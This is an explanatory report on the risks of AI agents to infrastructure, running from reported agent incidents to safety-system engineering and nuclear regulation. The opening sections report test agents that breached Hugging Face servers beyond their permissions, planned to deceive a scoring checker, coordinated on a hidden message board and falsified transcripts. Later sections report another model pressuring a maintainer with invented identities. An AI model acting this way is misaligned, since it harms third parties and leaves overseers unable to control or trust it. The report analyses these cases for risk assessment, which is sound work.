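Agents that were stuck found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the service as a message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *The Hugging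 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it, and some searched for clues in test records at Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

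The break-in started on 11 July. OpenAI found in its technical investigation that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and read some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access to several clusters.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. This resembles herding in markets, except that the agents were responding to messages instead of prices. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. Another agent objected in its reasoning to harming real infrastructure, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused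 to take part.

All these agents had the same owner, so they were not an agent ecosystem. One model did most of the damage, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In later tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Still, more than a thousand agents developed their own forms of communication within days, something Darius and colleagues had only imagined.

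### Late detection and an accidental end

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving notes on the same service since May. An alert led security staff to the message board on 27 June, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic took the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

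The attack faded mainly because many agents' runs ended at the same moment, around the start of 12 July. METR does not know why they ended. By that morning, every main coordinator it had identified was gone. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it, and OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI began a separate investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched its own case. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model.

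OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That much warning is useful to a company that can disconnect its servers, but in the earlier power grid example, frequency reached a dangerous level in six seconds.

The exact numbers are uncertain. METR's team had six days on site and used AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. OpenAI also chose the period METR could study and was allowed to remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

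### What other agents could reach

By late September 2026, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents at major developers, but some of these involved agents that only faked their results.

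Most of the known targets were websites that publish information. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, found signs that agents had probed the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, apparently looking for health and trade statistics. The International Energy Agency collects data on oil and electricity but does not run pipelines or power stations. The Mayo Clinic has equipment that could hurt people, but the evidence concerns its website.

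An Anthropic agent got past a paywall to retrieve vote totals in Georgia, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*. It did not change any election data or enter the voter registration system. Another agent filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have information about an unsolved murder. It could have had a physical effect if police had acted on the false tip. However, the form went to spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

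The same timeline describes a case that could have spread further. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. If such an attempt succeeds, the code can reach the computers of anyone who installs the software, including companies that run machinery. NotPetya reached Maersk in much the same way, through accounting software.

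India's national cybersecurity agency warned in October that AI agents being tested had entered organisations' live systems and accessed business records and personal data. It did not name the organisations or their industries, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them ran physical equipment. Yash Kadakia, a security consultant, pointed out in The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions themselves. That is worrying for any company that relies mainly on its staff noticing an intruder to stop an attack from spreading.

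### From the office network to the machinery

The agents at OpenAI looked for data because they expected it to help them with a test, and they had no reason to look for a pump or a circuit breaker. Their choice of targets is therefore weak evidence about whether agents could operate such equipment. Laboratory tests and cases in which people used AI to attack infrastructure are better evidence.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested two leading AI models on real industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. In one scenario, they got from the edge of the company network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found and moved a robotic arm within minutes.

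The researchers had given the agents the network's boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that a person had to approve every break-in and every physical action. In some cases, firewalls and separate network zones slowed or blocked the agents, and a motor set to local control would not start remotely. In other cases, the agents found a way around the obstacle. They also changed what operators saw on their screens, which could leave a control room as badly informed as FirstEnergy's was in 2003.

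Booz Allen sells security services, and a small laboratory is simpler than a working refinery, but the test still weakens the argument that agents can't harm machinery because they don't understand it. A more important limit is that the agents needed human approval, so the test doesn't show whether they would have moved the arm without it.

AI models are also better at planning attacks than at carrying them out. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and electricity systems and asked them to plan attacks. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5–92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best openly available model did so in 36.2%. But some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos stressed that its test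 did not show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks alone.

Attackers ran into a similar limit in January 2026, after entering the office network of a Mexican water utility. They used Anthropic's model Claude to explore the network, and it identified a device connected to the water controls as a possible way in, but they failed to get through. Hackers in France did more physical damage by manipulating supermarkets' refrigeration, which spoiled food and started fires. Small, poorly protected equipment may be easier to damage than a waterworks, but each failure affects fewer people.

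In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks in which attackers used AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026) notes that the attacks caused no major disruption. An attacker can break into an electricity company without gaining access to its switches.

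According to Thapa and colleagues, infrastructure operators have traditionally relied on separate control networks and on decisions made at human speed. The Mexican attackers failed to reach the control network, while the agents in Virginia reached it in a quarter of an hour. How well the separation works therefore depends heavily on how each site has built it.

Agents could also disable a system by accident. On 4 July, agents generated so much activity that they knocked out OpenAI's software service. Similar traffic could overload a utility's alarm system or a port's booking system.

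### What a $100 billion blackout would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the research institute GovAI, estimates that a cyberattack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, the expert survey's threshold for a catastrophe. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

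The estimate works out to about $143 per person per day ($100 billion / 700 million). At that rate, a one-day blackout for the 50 million people affected in 2003 would cost about $7 billion, which is within the range of estimates for that blackout. A disruption 10,000 times smaller than GovAI's scenario would leave 280,000 people without power for six hours. This is similar in scale to the December 2015 attack on Ukrainian electricity companies, which cut power to about 225,000 customers for a few hours.

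An older scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge affects a similar number of people but has a much higher maximum cost. Hackers cut off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., and the economy loses as much as $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. At GovAI's daily rate, a week without power for that many people would cost about $93 billion, so a $1 trillion loss would require a much longer blackout or much larger indirect losses.

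GovAI considered two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage equipment that the grid can't do without, or they could start a cascade and then prevent power from being restored. The 2003 blackout suggests that preventing restoration is harder than starting a cascade, since it began without any attacker, but every affected part of the United States had power again after four days. Attackers would have to keep thwarting repair crews who knew that something was wrong.

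GovAI found that the main constraint in both cases is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical skill. Powerful states may already have this ability, but fear of retaliation gives them good reason not to use it outside a war. If AI gave less skilled attackers the same ability, GovAI expects it would probably also create more serious dangers in other fields.

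GovAI therefore advises against using the $100 billion scenario as the trigger for costly precautions designed specifically for it. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage seem considerably easier and could be a more useful warning level. This conclusion applies to deliberate attacks. In an accidental failure among agents, the same physical obstacles would exist, but no one would be trying to overcome them.

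### Could agents do the coordinating?

The Hugging Face attack is the best reason to think that agents could loosen GovAI's constraint. In that attack, hundreds of agents divided up the work, shared tools and passed on discoveries without a human organiser. People with the right mix of skills are rare and take years to train, but anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of a capable agent.

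However, that attack was much simpler to coordinate. About 700 agents concentrated on one company, and a discovery by any of them could help all the others. A hundred electricity companies would have different equipment, networks and staff. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, said in November 2026 that until about 2021 attackers had to build each physically destructive attack for a specific target. Substations in Washington and Tokyo, he said, used different equipment and communications, according to Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*. His remark implies that infrastructure has become more alike since then, which would make one successful method useful in more places.

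Secrecy also gets harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose an attacker has to stay hidden at n sites until everything is ready, and each site has an independent probability q of discovering the intrusion. The probability that nobody notices is

(1 − q)^n

With 100 sites and a 1% chance of discovery at each, the attacker stays hidden 37% of the time. With a 5% chance, that falls to 0.6%. One discovery might not ruin the attack, but a warning from one company could lead the others to search their own networks. If the agents share one message board, an investigator who finds it can read about the entire operation.

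The OpenAI agents were good at exploring but poor at working together. Some duplicated one another's work, and one agent's programs blocked a queue that others needed and kept running after they asked the agent to pause. Such mistakes only waste time when a group can try again, but they could ruin an attack that has to hit many substations at once. More capable models may coordinate better, and a human attacker could give them a plan and a fixed chain of command.

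Computing power is another limit. If every target needed as many agents as Hugging Face did, a hundred targets would need 70,000. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for one test, so a large AI company could run that many. The agents' work stopped when their runs ended, so an owner who notices in time can stop the whole group. That protection is lost if the agents have copied themselves to computers their owner doesn't control, or if the owner is the attacker.

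Self-spreading malware avoids much of this difficulty because it needs no coordinator. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that WannaCry, a worm that damaged data around the world in 2017, caused about $1 billion in damage, and NotPetya about $10 billion. An accidental "kill switch" in WannaCry's code stopped it after seven hours. GovAI thinks either worm could have caused around $100 billion in damage with modest changes to its code. It also thinks such an attack requires a narrower set of skills than blacking out the grid. A worm like that could stop ports around the world without reaching their controls, just as NotPetya stopped some of Maersk's terminals.

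## Safety systems and hardwired interlocks: the Triton attack of 2017

In 2017, intruders reached the computers that were supposed to shut down a Saudi refinery in an emergency. If they had disabled those computers, a dangerous rise in pressure could have continued without an automatic shutdown. But their malware, later named Triton, contained mistakes, and the plant shut itself down. Owners of hazardous plants try not to depend on such luck, so they use several layers of protection, the last of which usually contains no software.

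### Four layers of protection

Consider a heated vessel that normally holds gas at a pressure of 15 bar, about 15 times that of the atmosphere (the figures are invented). If the pressure rises, the layers act in turn:

| Layer | Acts at | What happens | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | 15 bar | The controller adjusts the steam valve | Faulty software, a wrong set-point |
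| Alarm and operator | 17 bar | A person closes the steam valve | False readings, too many alarms |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | 18 bar | A separate steam valve closes automatically | A hidden fault, altered software |
| Relief valve | 20 bar | Gas escapes, usually to a flare that burns it | Corrosion, blockage, a valve that is too small |

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes two kinds of automatic protection in its *Control systems*. A trip responds after the plant has crossed a limit, and should normally stay in force until someone resets it. An interlock acts before that, blocking an action until it is safe and then releasing by itself.

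A relief valve needs neither a computer nor electricity. A spring holds a disc shut against the gas, and the disc lifts when

P × A > F

where P is the pressure, A the area of the disc and F the force of the spring. If the spring presses with 5,000 newtons on a disc of 25 square centimetres, the valve opens at 20 bar. No message can change this, because the valve has no way to receive one. Someone would have to go to the valve and adjust the spring.

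A hardwired trip relay can be almost as simple. An electric current through a coil holds a contact closed, which keeps the steam valve open. When the pressure gets too high, a switch breaks the circuit, a spring pulls the contact apart and the valve shuts. A cut wire or a power failure has the same effect, so the most likely breakdowns leave the vessel safe. However, many modern relays contain software, and some accept new settings over a network. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks and defences, therefore recommends in *Mechanical Protection Layers* (2020) that devices in this last layer have "minimal digital components".

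Mechanical devices protect only against the dangers that engineers designed them for. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Workers had overfilled a distillation tower, and its relief valves opened, but the hot liquid they released overflowed from a vent stack and caught fire. A relief valve also can't stop a poisonous gas from leaking through a cracked pipe. A plant may depend on the SIS to detect such a leak and close the right valves.

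### What happened at the Saudi plant

In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a huge refining and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the French company that made the controller, tested it on site and in a laboratory, according to E&E News. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the complex, although the engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time, investigators noticed suspicious traffic between the office network and the control network, and then found Triton on the safety system. The plant stayed shut for more than a week.

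The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and that the plant then went into a safe state. E&E News describes the shutdown more dramatically, as a last attempt to prevent a gas release and an explosion. The pressure and temperature were apparently normal, as the screens showed. The danger was that a real emergency might come later, after the intruders had taken over the equipment meant to deal with it.

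American prosecutors allege that this was the purpose. In a 2021 indictment, they accuse Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute, of hacking the refinery with others between May and September 2017. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says that he and the others designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested these allegations. The indictment doesn't name the refinery, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia. Earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh.

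A key switch on the front panel of each controller could have stopped the intruders. Engineers can load new software from a workstation only when the switch is set to "program", as Schneider's Andrew Kling explained in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*. Staff should turn the switch back after making a change and remove the key. The security company Dragos found that the switch was set to "program" during the attack, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. It also found that the plant had connected the safety system to its operations network, against recommended practice. E&E News counts at least six compromised controllers and reports that the intruders could overwrite only those that someone had left in "program" mode.

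In *Saudi Arabia Cyber Attacks*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Mostia (2018) accused the press of stirring up fear. He agreed that the attack was serious but pointed out that the plant had broken several basic rules. It had left the switch in the wrong position and used the same engineering terminals for normal control and for the safety system. A plant that followed the rules would have been much harder to attack. But a physical switch protects a controller only while people keep using it correctly, and a plant can run for years with the switch in the wrong position before the mistake causes any harm.

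The FBI therefore recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in "program" mode. It also advises owners to audit the keys, lock the controllers in cabinets and keep safety systems on isolated networks. Schneider fixed the weakness in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned almost four years later that companies were still using older versions.

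The safeguard that worked was the controllers' ability to detect an internal inconsistency and stop the plant. Safety systems in general have this strength, because tampering that goes slightly wrong is likely to cause a shutdown. It would have helped less against malware without the bugs. The intruders also had a chance to learn from their mistakes, since the FBI says they later got back into one of the plant's file servers to find out how the plant had responded.

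No AI was involved, and the intruders needed a lot of skill and time. They tailored Triton to one controller model and particular versions of its software, so the same code would have been useless at most other plants. AI agents could reduce the work of adapting such code to each new plant, although nothing in this case shows that they can. The agents would still face the same switch, as Booz Allen's agents faced a motor set to local control.

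### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 shows what can happen when a manufacturer removes hardware protection and relies on software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the machine to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Each treatment needed a different beam and different equipment in the beam's path, and a mismatch between the two could burn a patient severely.

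The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented unsafe operation, and its computer only added convenience. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL gave the new machine's software more responsibility for safety and decided not to duplicate all of the old hardware. One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing code from earlier machines.

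Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. The first, a woman in Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible.

AECL blamed the second overdose, in Ontario, on a faulty switch. In November 1985, a Canadian government agency asked the company for more hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed, the first in Washington state. AECL told the hospital there that the machine could not have caused an overdose and that no similar incidents had occurred, although the company had itself investigated the Ontario case.

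The overdoses happened partly because several tasks in the program used the same memory without proper coordination. The result could depend on exactly when an operator typed something, so the machine could work correctly through many treatments and then deliver an overdose. Investigators later found a related fault in the Therac-20's software, but it had injured nobody because that machine's hardware interlocks prevented an overdose.

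AECL had therefore mistaken the safety of a whole machine for the safety of its software. People could make the same mistake about the AI program that controls two valves at a plant in Yokkaichi. The plant's independent alarms and interlocks have been in place throughout, so the program's good record does not show that it would be safe without them.

The repairs restored an independent layer of protection. Leveson and Turner describe a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after one pulse, whether the cause is a broken component or an undiscovered software error.

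Manufacturers have continued to replace hardware with software. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often replaces standard backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons, and often controls the hardware backups that remain. This is the judgement of an engineer with long experience investigating accidents, not a count, so it doesn't show what share of interlocks a message could now change.

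Software has advantages in a safety system because it can compare dozens of readings, test itself continually and record why it stopped the plant. HSE nevertheless advises choosing simple technology over complex where possible. It notes that IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, places stricter requirements on parts whose behaviour is not well defined, and it gives programmable systems as an example. A learned model fits that description better than most programs do. Engineers can't list the ways in which a neural network fails, as they can with a relay.

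### How reliable the layers are

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when it is needed. According to a guide from Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors, this probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at SIL 1, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at SIL 2. SIL 3 and SIL 4 are each ten times stricter than the level before.

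The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. Suppose the sensor fails 0.09% of the time, the controller 0.01% and the shut-off valve 0.4% (the figures are invented). The whole chain then fails about 0.5% of the time, which is SIL 2, even though the controller alone would qualify for SIL 3. HSE warns that the complete system still needs to be checked even when its components are certified.

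Much depends on testing, because a shut-off valve can rust in the open position without anyone noticing until the plant needs it. HSE explains that the chance of such a hidden fault grows until someone finds and repairs it. If hidden faults arise λ times a year and staff test the system every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is about

λ × T / 2

With one fault per century and a test every year, the average probability that the system fails when needed is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.005. If the owner tests only every four years to save money, the probability rises to 0.02 and the system drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

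Engineers combine the layers by multiplying. Suppose the normal controller lets the pressure get dangerously high once in ten years. That is close to the best record an owner may assume, because HSE does not let owners claim that an ordinary control system fails less than about once in 11 years (10⁻⁵ per hour). Operators fail to respond correctly one time in ten, which is HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system. The SIS fails five times in a thousand. The pressure then gets past all three layers

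0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year

or once in 20,000 years. A relief valve would reduce this further. For a first estimate, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) assumes that a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, which would make the interval two million years, although it adds that the figure is very sensitive to how the valve is used.

AI could raise the first number without touching the safety equipment. A program that saves energy by running the vessel closer to its limits might cause a dangerous pressure every year instead of every ten years. The result would be 1 × 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005 a year, which is once in 2,000 years. Owners can watch for this because every SIS trip leaves a record. If trips become more frequent after the program takes over, the plant has become less safe, even if nobody has been hurt.

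The multiplication gives too many failures if demands become much more frequent. With ten demands a year and no operators to help, it would give five failures a century (10 × 0.005 × 100), but the system in this example develops only one hidden fault a century. Almost every fault would lead to an accident, because a dangerous pressure would arrive before the next test. HSE therefore uses failures per hour for systems that must act more than once a year.

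Leveson distrusts all such calculations. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a risk calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. AECL's safety analysis gave the computer a 1-in-100-billion chance of selecting the wrong energy. It did not justify the number and left out software errors. Leveson prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that someone can verify. She reports that the navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme, and had lost none under it in 54 years.

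Her sample is biased, since plants where the calculation was right don't produce accident reports. The navy also changed much more than its attitude to probabilities. But her criticism applies to any layer calculation that treats software failures like valve failures. Testing can show how often valves stick, but a programming error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The calculation is more useful for finding which layer matters most than for proving that a plant is safe.

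### When the layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. They don't in a common-cause failure, where one cause makes several layers fail. HSE lists many things that separate protections can share, including power supplies, rooms, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff. For example, a technician who misunderstands the manual may calibrate both pressure sensors wrongly.

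A common way to estimate the effect is to assume that a share β of each device's failures comes from a cause that also disables its twin. If each device fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Two independent safety systems that each fail with probability 0.005 would both fail 25 times in a million. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, both fail about 520 times in a million, roughly 20 times as often. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so adding a third identical system would hardly reduce it.

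The controllers at Petro Rabigh contained three processors each, so that two working ones could outvote a broken one. Voting works well against random faults. If each processor has a 1% chance of giving a wrong answer, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But all three run the same program, so a flaw or malware in that program can make them all wrong at once. Protection against this has to come from something that doesn't run that program, such as a relief valve or a controller from another manufacturer.

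Under a related AIChE rule, normal control counts as a layer of protection only if it did not cause the dangerous event. An AI program that both adjusts the steam valve and reports the vessel's condition to the operators would fail the same test. If it reads the pressure as too low, it will overheat the vessel and report that everything is fine. The operators' chance of failure then rises from one in ten to almost certain.

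More safety systems would fail at once if software caused trouble at many plants simultaneously. Suppose a faulty update makes the normal controllers at 1,000 plants raise the pressure within the same minute, too fast for operators to react. About five safety systems would fail (1,000 × 0.005). Normally, the same plants would together have one such failure every 20 years (1,000 × 0.00005 = 0.05 a year), so the update would cause as many failures as they would otherwise have in 100 years.

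Relief valves would probably still prevent most of the harm. If each valve fails one time in a hundred, the chance that at least one of the five fails is about 5%. Without the valves, five accidents as deadly as the one at Texas City would kill 75 people, but a poisonous release near a city can kill thousands, as one did in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

The average of five would be the same whether or not the safety systems fail independently. If every plant used the same controller, and its whole 0.005 chance of failure came from one programming error that particular conditions trigger everywhere, then no safety system would fail in 199 out of 200 such events, and all 1,000 would fail in the other one. An owner who looked only at a single plant's figures could not tell whether failures were independent or shared.

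### When correct trips make a shortage worse

A safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts down one plant to protect it, regardless of who needs the plant's output. Usually other plants can make up the difference. When many plants stop together, the lost output matters a great deal, even if every shutdown was justified.

Suppose ten power stations, each able to produce 1,000 megawatts, are each producing 900 to meet demand of 9,000. A faulty program gives two stations settings that overheat their boilers, so safety systems shut those stations down. The other eight can supply only 8,000 megawatts, and the grid frequency falls. If it falls far enough, automatic protection disconnects the remaining turbines too, because running at the wrong speed can crack their blades. Disconnecting a turbine protects it but worsens the shortage for those still running.

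Grid operators break this chain by setting relays to cut off customers well before most power stations have to disconnect. This works only if someone has compared the settings of equipment that belongs to many different owners. Nobody had done so in Virginia, where data centres disconnected from the grid at the same time to protect their own servers.

Designers of safety systems also accept some unnecessary trips in order to miss fewer real dangers. If each of two independent sensors has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure, a system that trips when either one reads high misses it only 0.01% of the time. But a false reading from either sensor also stops the plant, so false trips become twice as common as with one sensor. This trade-off is sensible for one refinery, but on a grid that is already short of power, a false trip at a large power station could start a blackout.

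Restarting a plant can take longer than the original fault would suggest. Nothing burst or burned at Petro Rabigh, but the plant was down for more than a week. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, said that the integrity of the plant's systems "can no longer be trusted". If owners found the same malware or programming error in a controller used at hundreds of refineries and power stations, they might have to keep undamaged plants shut until specialists had checked each one.

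## Legal limits on what software may control: the Davis-Besse worm and the rules in force

Owners of nuclear plants have much less freedom than owners of chemical plants to decide how closely to connect software to their safety equipment, because regulators require nuclear plants to keep protective systems separate from ordinary computers. In January 2003, a computer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled two monitoring systems for hours. It did not affect the equipment that controls the reactor or shuts it down.

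### Five hours without a safety display

The worm, called Slammer, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected server sent 376-byte packets of data to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began to do the same. A server on a 100-megabit-per-second network could send up to about 33,000 packets a second (100,000,000 / (376 × 8)), which would leave almost no capacity for other traffic.

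FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, had a firewall that blocked such packets. The worm got around it through the private line of a consultant who supplied one of the company's programs, according to *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. The line joined the corporate network behind the firewall, and the worm spread from there into the plant's own network. FirstEnergy put a firewall between the two networks only after the infection.

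The plant's computers slowed during the morning of 25 January. At 4:50 p.m., operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the reactor's most important readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m., they also lost the plant process computer, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Slammer caused both outages by filling the network that the systems used to communicate, without sending either one a harmful command.

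Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. They also didn't know that the NRC had warned plants in February 2002 about connections that bypass firewalls, because FirstEnergy's IT staff had handled the warning without telling them. The company's IT staff and grid operators had a similar communication failure seven months later, on the day of the 2003 blackout.

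The worm did not spread from the plant network to the reactor's protective equipment. According to OODA Loop (2003), the NRC said its rules required safety-related systems to be isolated or to send data without receiving any. The safety display also had an analogue backup, which the worm could not infect.

The reactor had been out of service since February 2002, after which workers had found a large hole in its lid. It contained no fuel and posed little danger that day, so the incident doesn't show how well operators would have managed without the display during an accident. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, wrote to the NRC that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". Markey (2003) also asked whether staff could have shut down the infected server safely with the reactor running.

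A commission spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that the systems did not formally count as safety equipment. FirstEnergy had therefore broken no NRC requirement. Markey replied that the requirements might be inadequate. He had a good argument, since plants had installed such displays because of the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators had misunderstood the state of the reactor.

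### What American law requires at a reactor

The main American limits on reactor software are older than modern AI and apply to any program. One design rule requires owners to separate the systems that protect a reactor from those that control it. Suppose four sensors measure the pressure in a reactor, any two high readings shut it down, and the normal controller also uses the first sensor. If that sensor wrongly reads low, the controller may raise the pressure, and the sensor will not detect the danger. The other three sensors must still be able to trigger a shutdown, even if one of them also fails.

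Four sensors are little help if the computers that read them all run the same faulty program. Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants for digital safety systems to consider a software fault that disables every copy at once. They must either show that the plant would remain safe or provide a different means of protection, such as a system that doesn't use the same software. In 2023, the commission began to accept risk calculations as a reason to omit the additional system. Leveson's objection that people use such calculations to dismiss software failures applies here too.

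The law also limits who may operate the controls. Only a person with an NRC operator's licence, or a trainee under supervision, may move equipment that directly changes a reactor's power. Anyone using other equipment that could affect the power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. A bidding program therefore may not raise a reactor's output by itself when the price of electricity rises. These rules can keep a failure in the market from reaching the reactor, but that depends on the operator questioning unusual requests.

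In 2009, the NRC added a cybersecurity rule that covers computers used for safety, security and emergency preparedness. It would probably cover the display that failed at Davis-Besse. Under the main guide to the rule, data may flow out of the networks that contain safety and control systems but not into them. Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a link with a transmitter on the inside and only a receiver on the outside. An AI model in the company's office could then read the reactor's temperature but not send a command back. A worker could still carry malware past the diode on a USB stick, so the rule also requires protection inside the network.

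The nuclear industry petitioned for a narrower rule, arguing that the cost of protecting computers not directly related to preventing radiological sabotage was unjustified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied the petition in 2021. The narrower rule might have excluded monitoring systems like the ones that Slammer disabled.

### A scale for AI, but no separate rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 describes five levels of AI use. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, AI helps with tasks such as optimisation that do not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, but a person checks and carries out each one. At level 3, AI makes the decisions and operates equipment under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without relying on supervision. The program that controls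 two valves in Yokkaichi would be at level 3 if it did a comparable job in a nuclear plant.

The plan distinguishes autonomy from ordinary automation. A conventional protection system shuts down a reactor when a measurement crosses a limit, and engineers chose both the limit and the response. In an autonomous system, both come from training on data. Higher levels of autonomy may need closer scrutiny, but the plan calls these levels "notional", and reports in its series are not legally binding.

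The scale is less useful for programs whose influence is indirect. If a program that decides which alarms to show hides the wrong one, operators could lose track of the plant's condition, as FirstEnergy's did in August 2003. Yet the program might seem to belong at level 1, because it neither operates anything nor recommends an action. An owner would need to classify it by what happens when it fails.

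An NRC data scientist said a review had found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). But Nuclear Engineering International lists several gaps in the NRC's guidance, including testing before operation and periodic testing afterwards. Another gap concerns air and radiation in the control room. The guidance is written to keep conditions there safe for people, but if AI ran the plant, the guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment.

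As of November 2026, the commission's AI page listed a strategy, a steering committee and a public workshop, but no rule specifically for AI in power plants. The page had been renamed *Super Intelligence* (2026) after an executive order changed the government's terminology.

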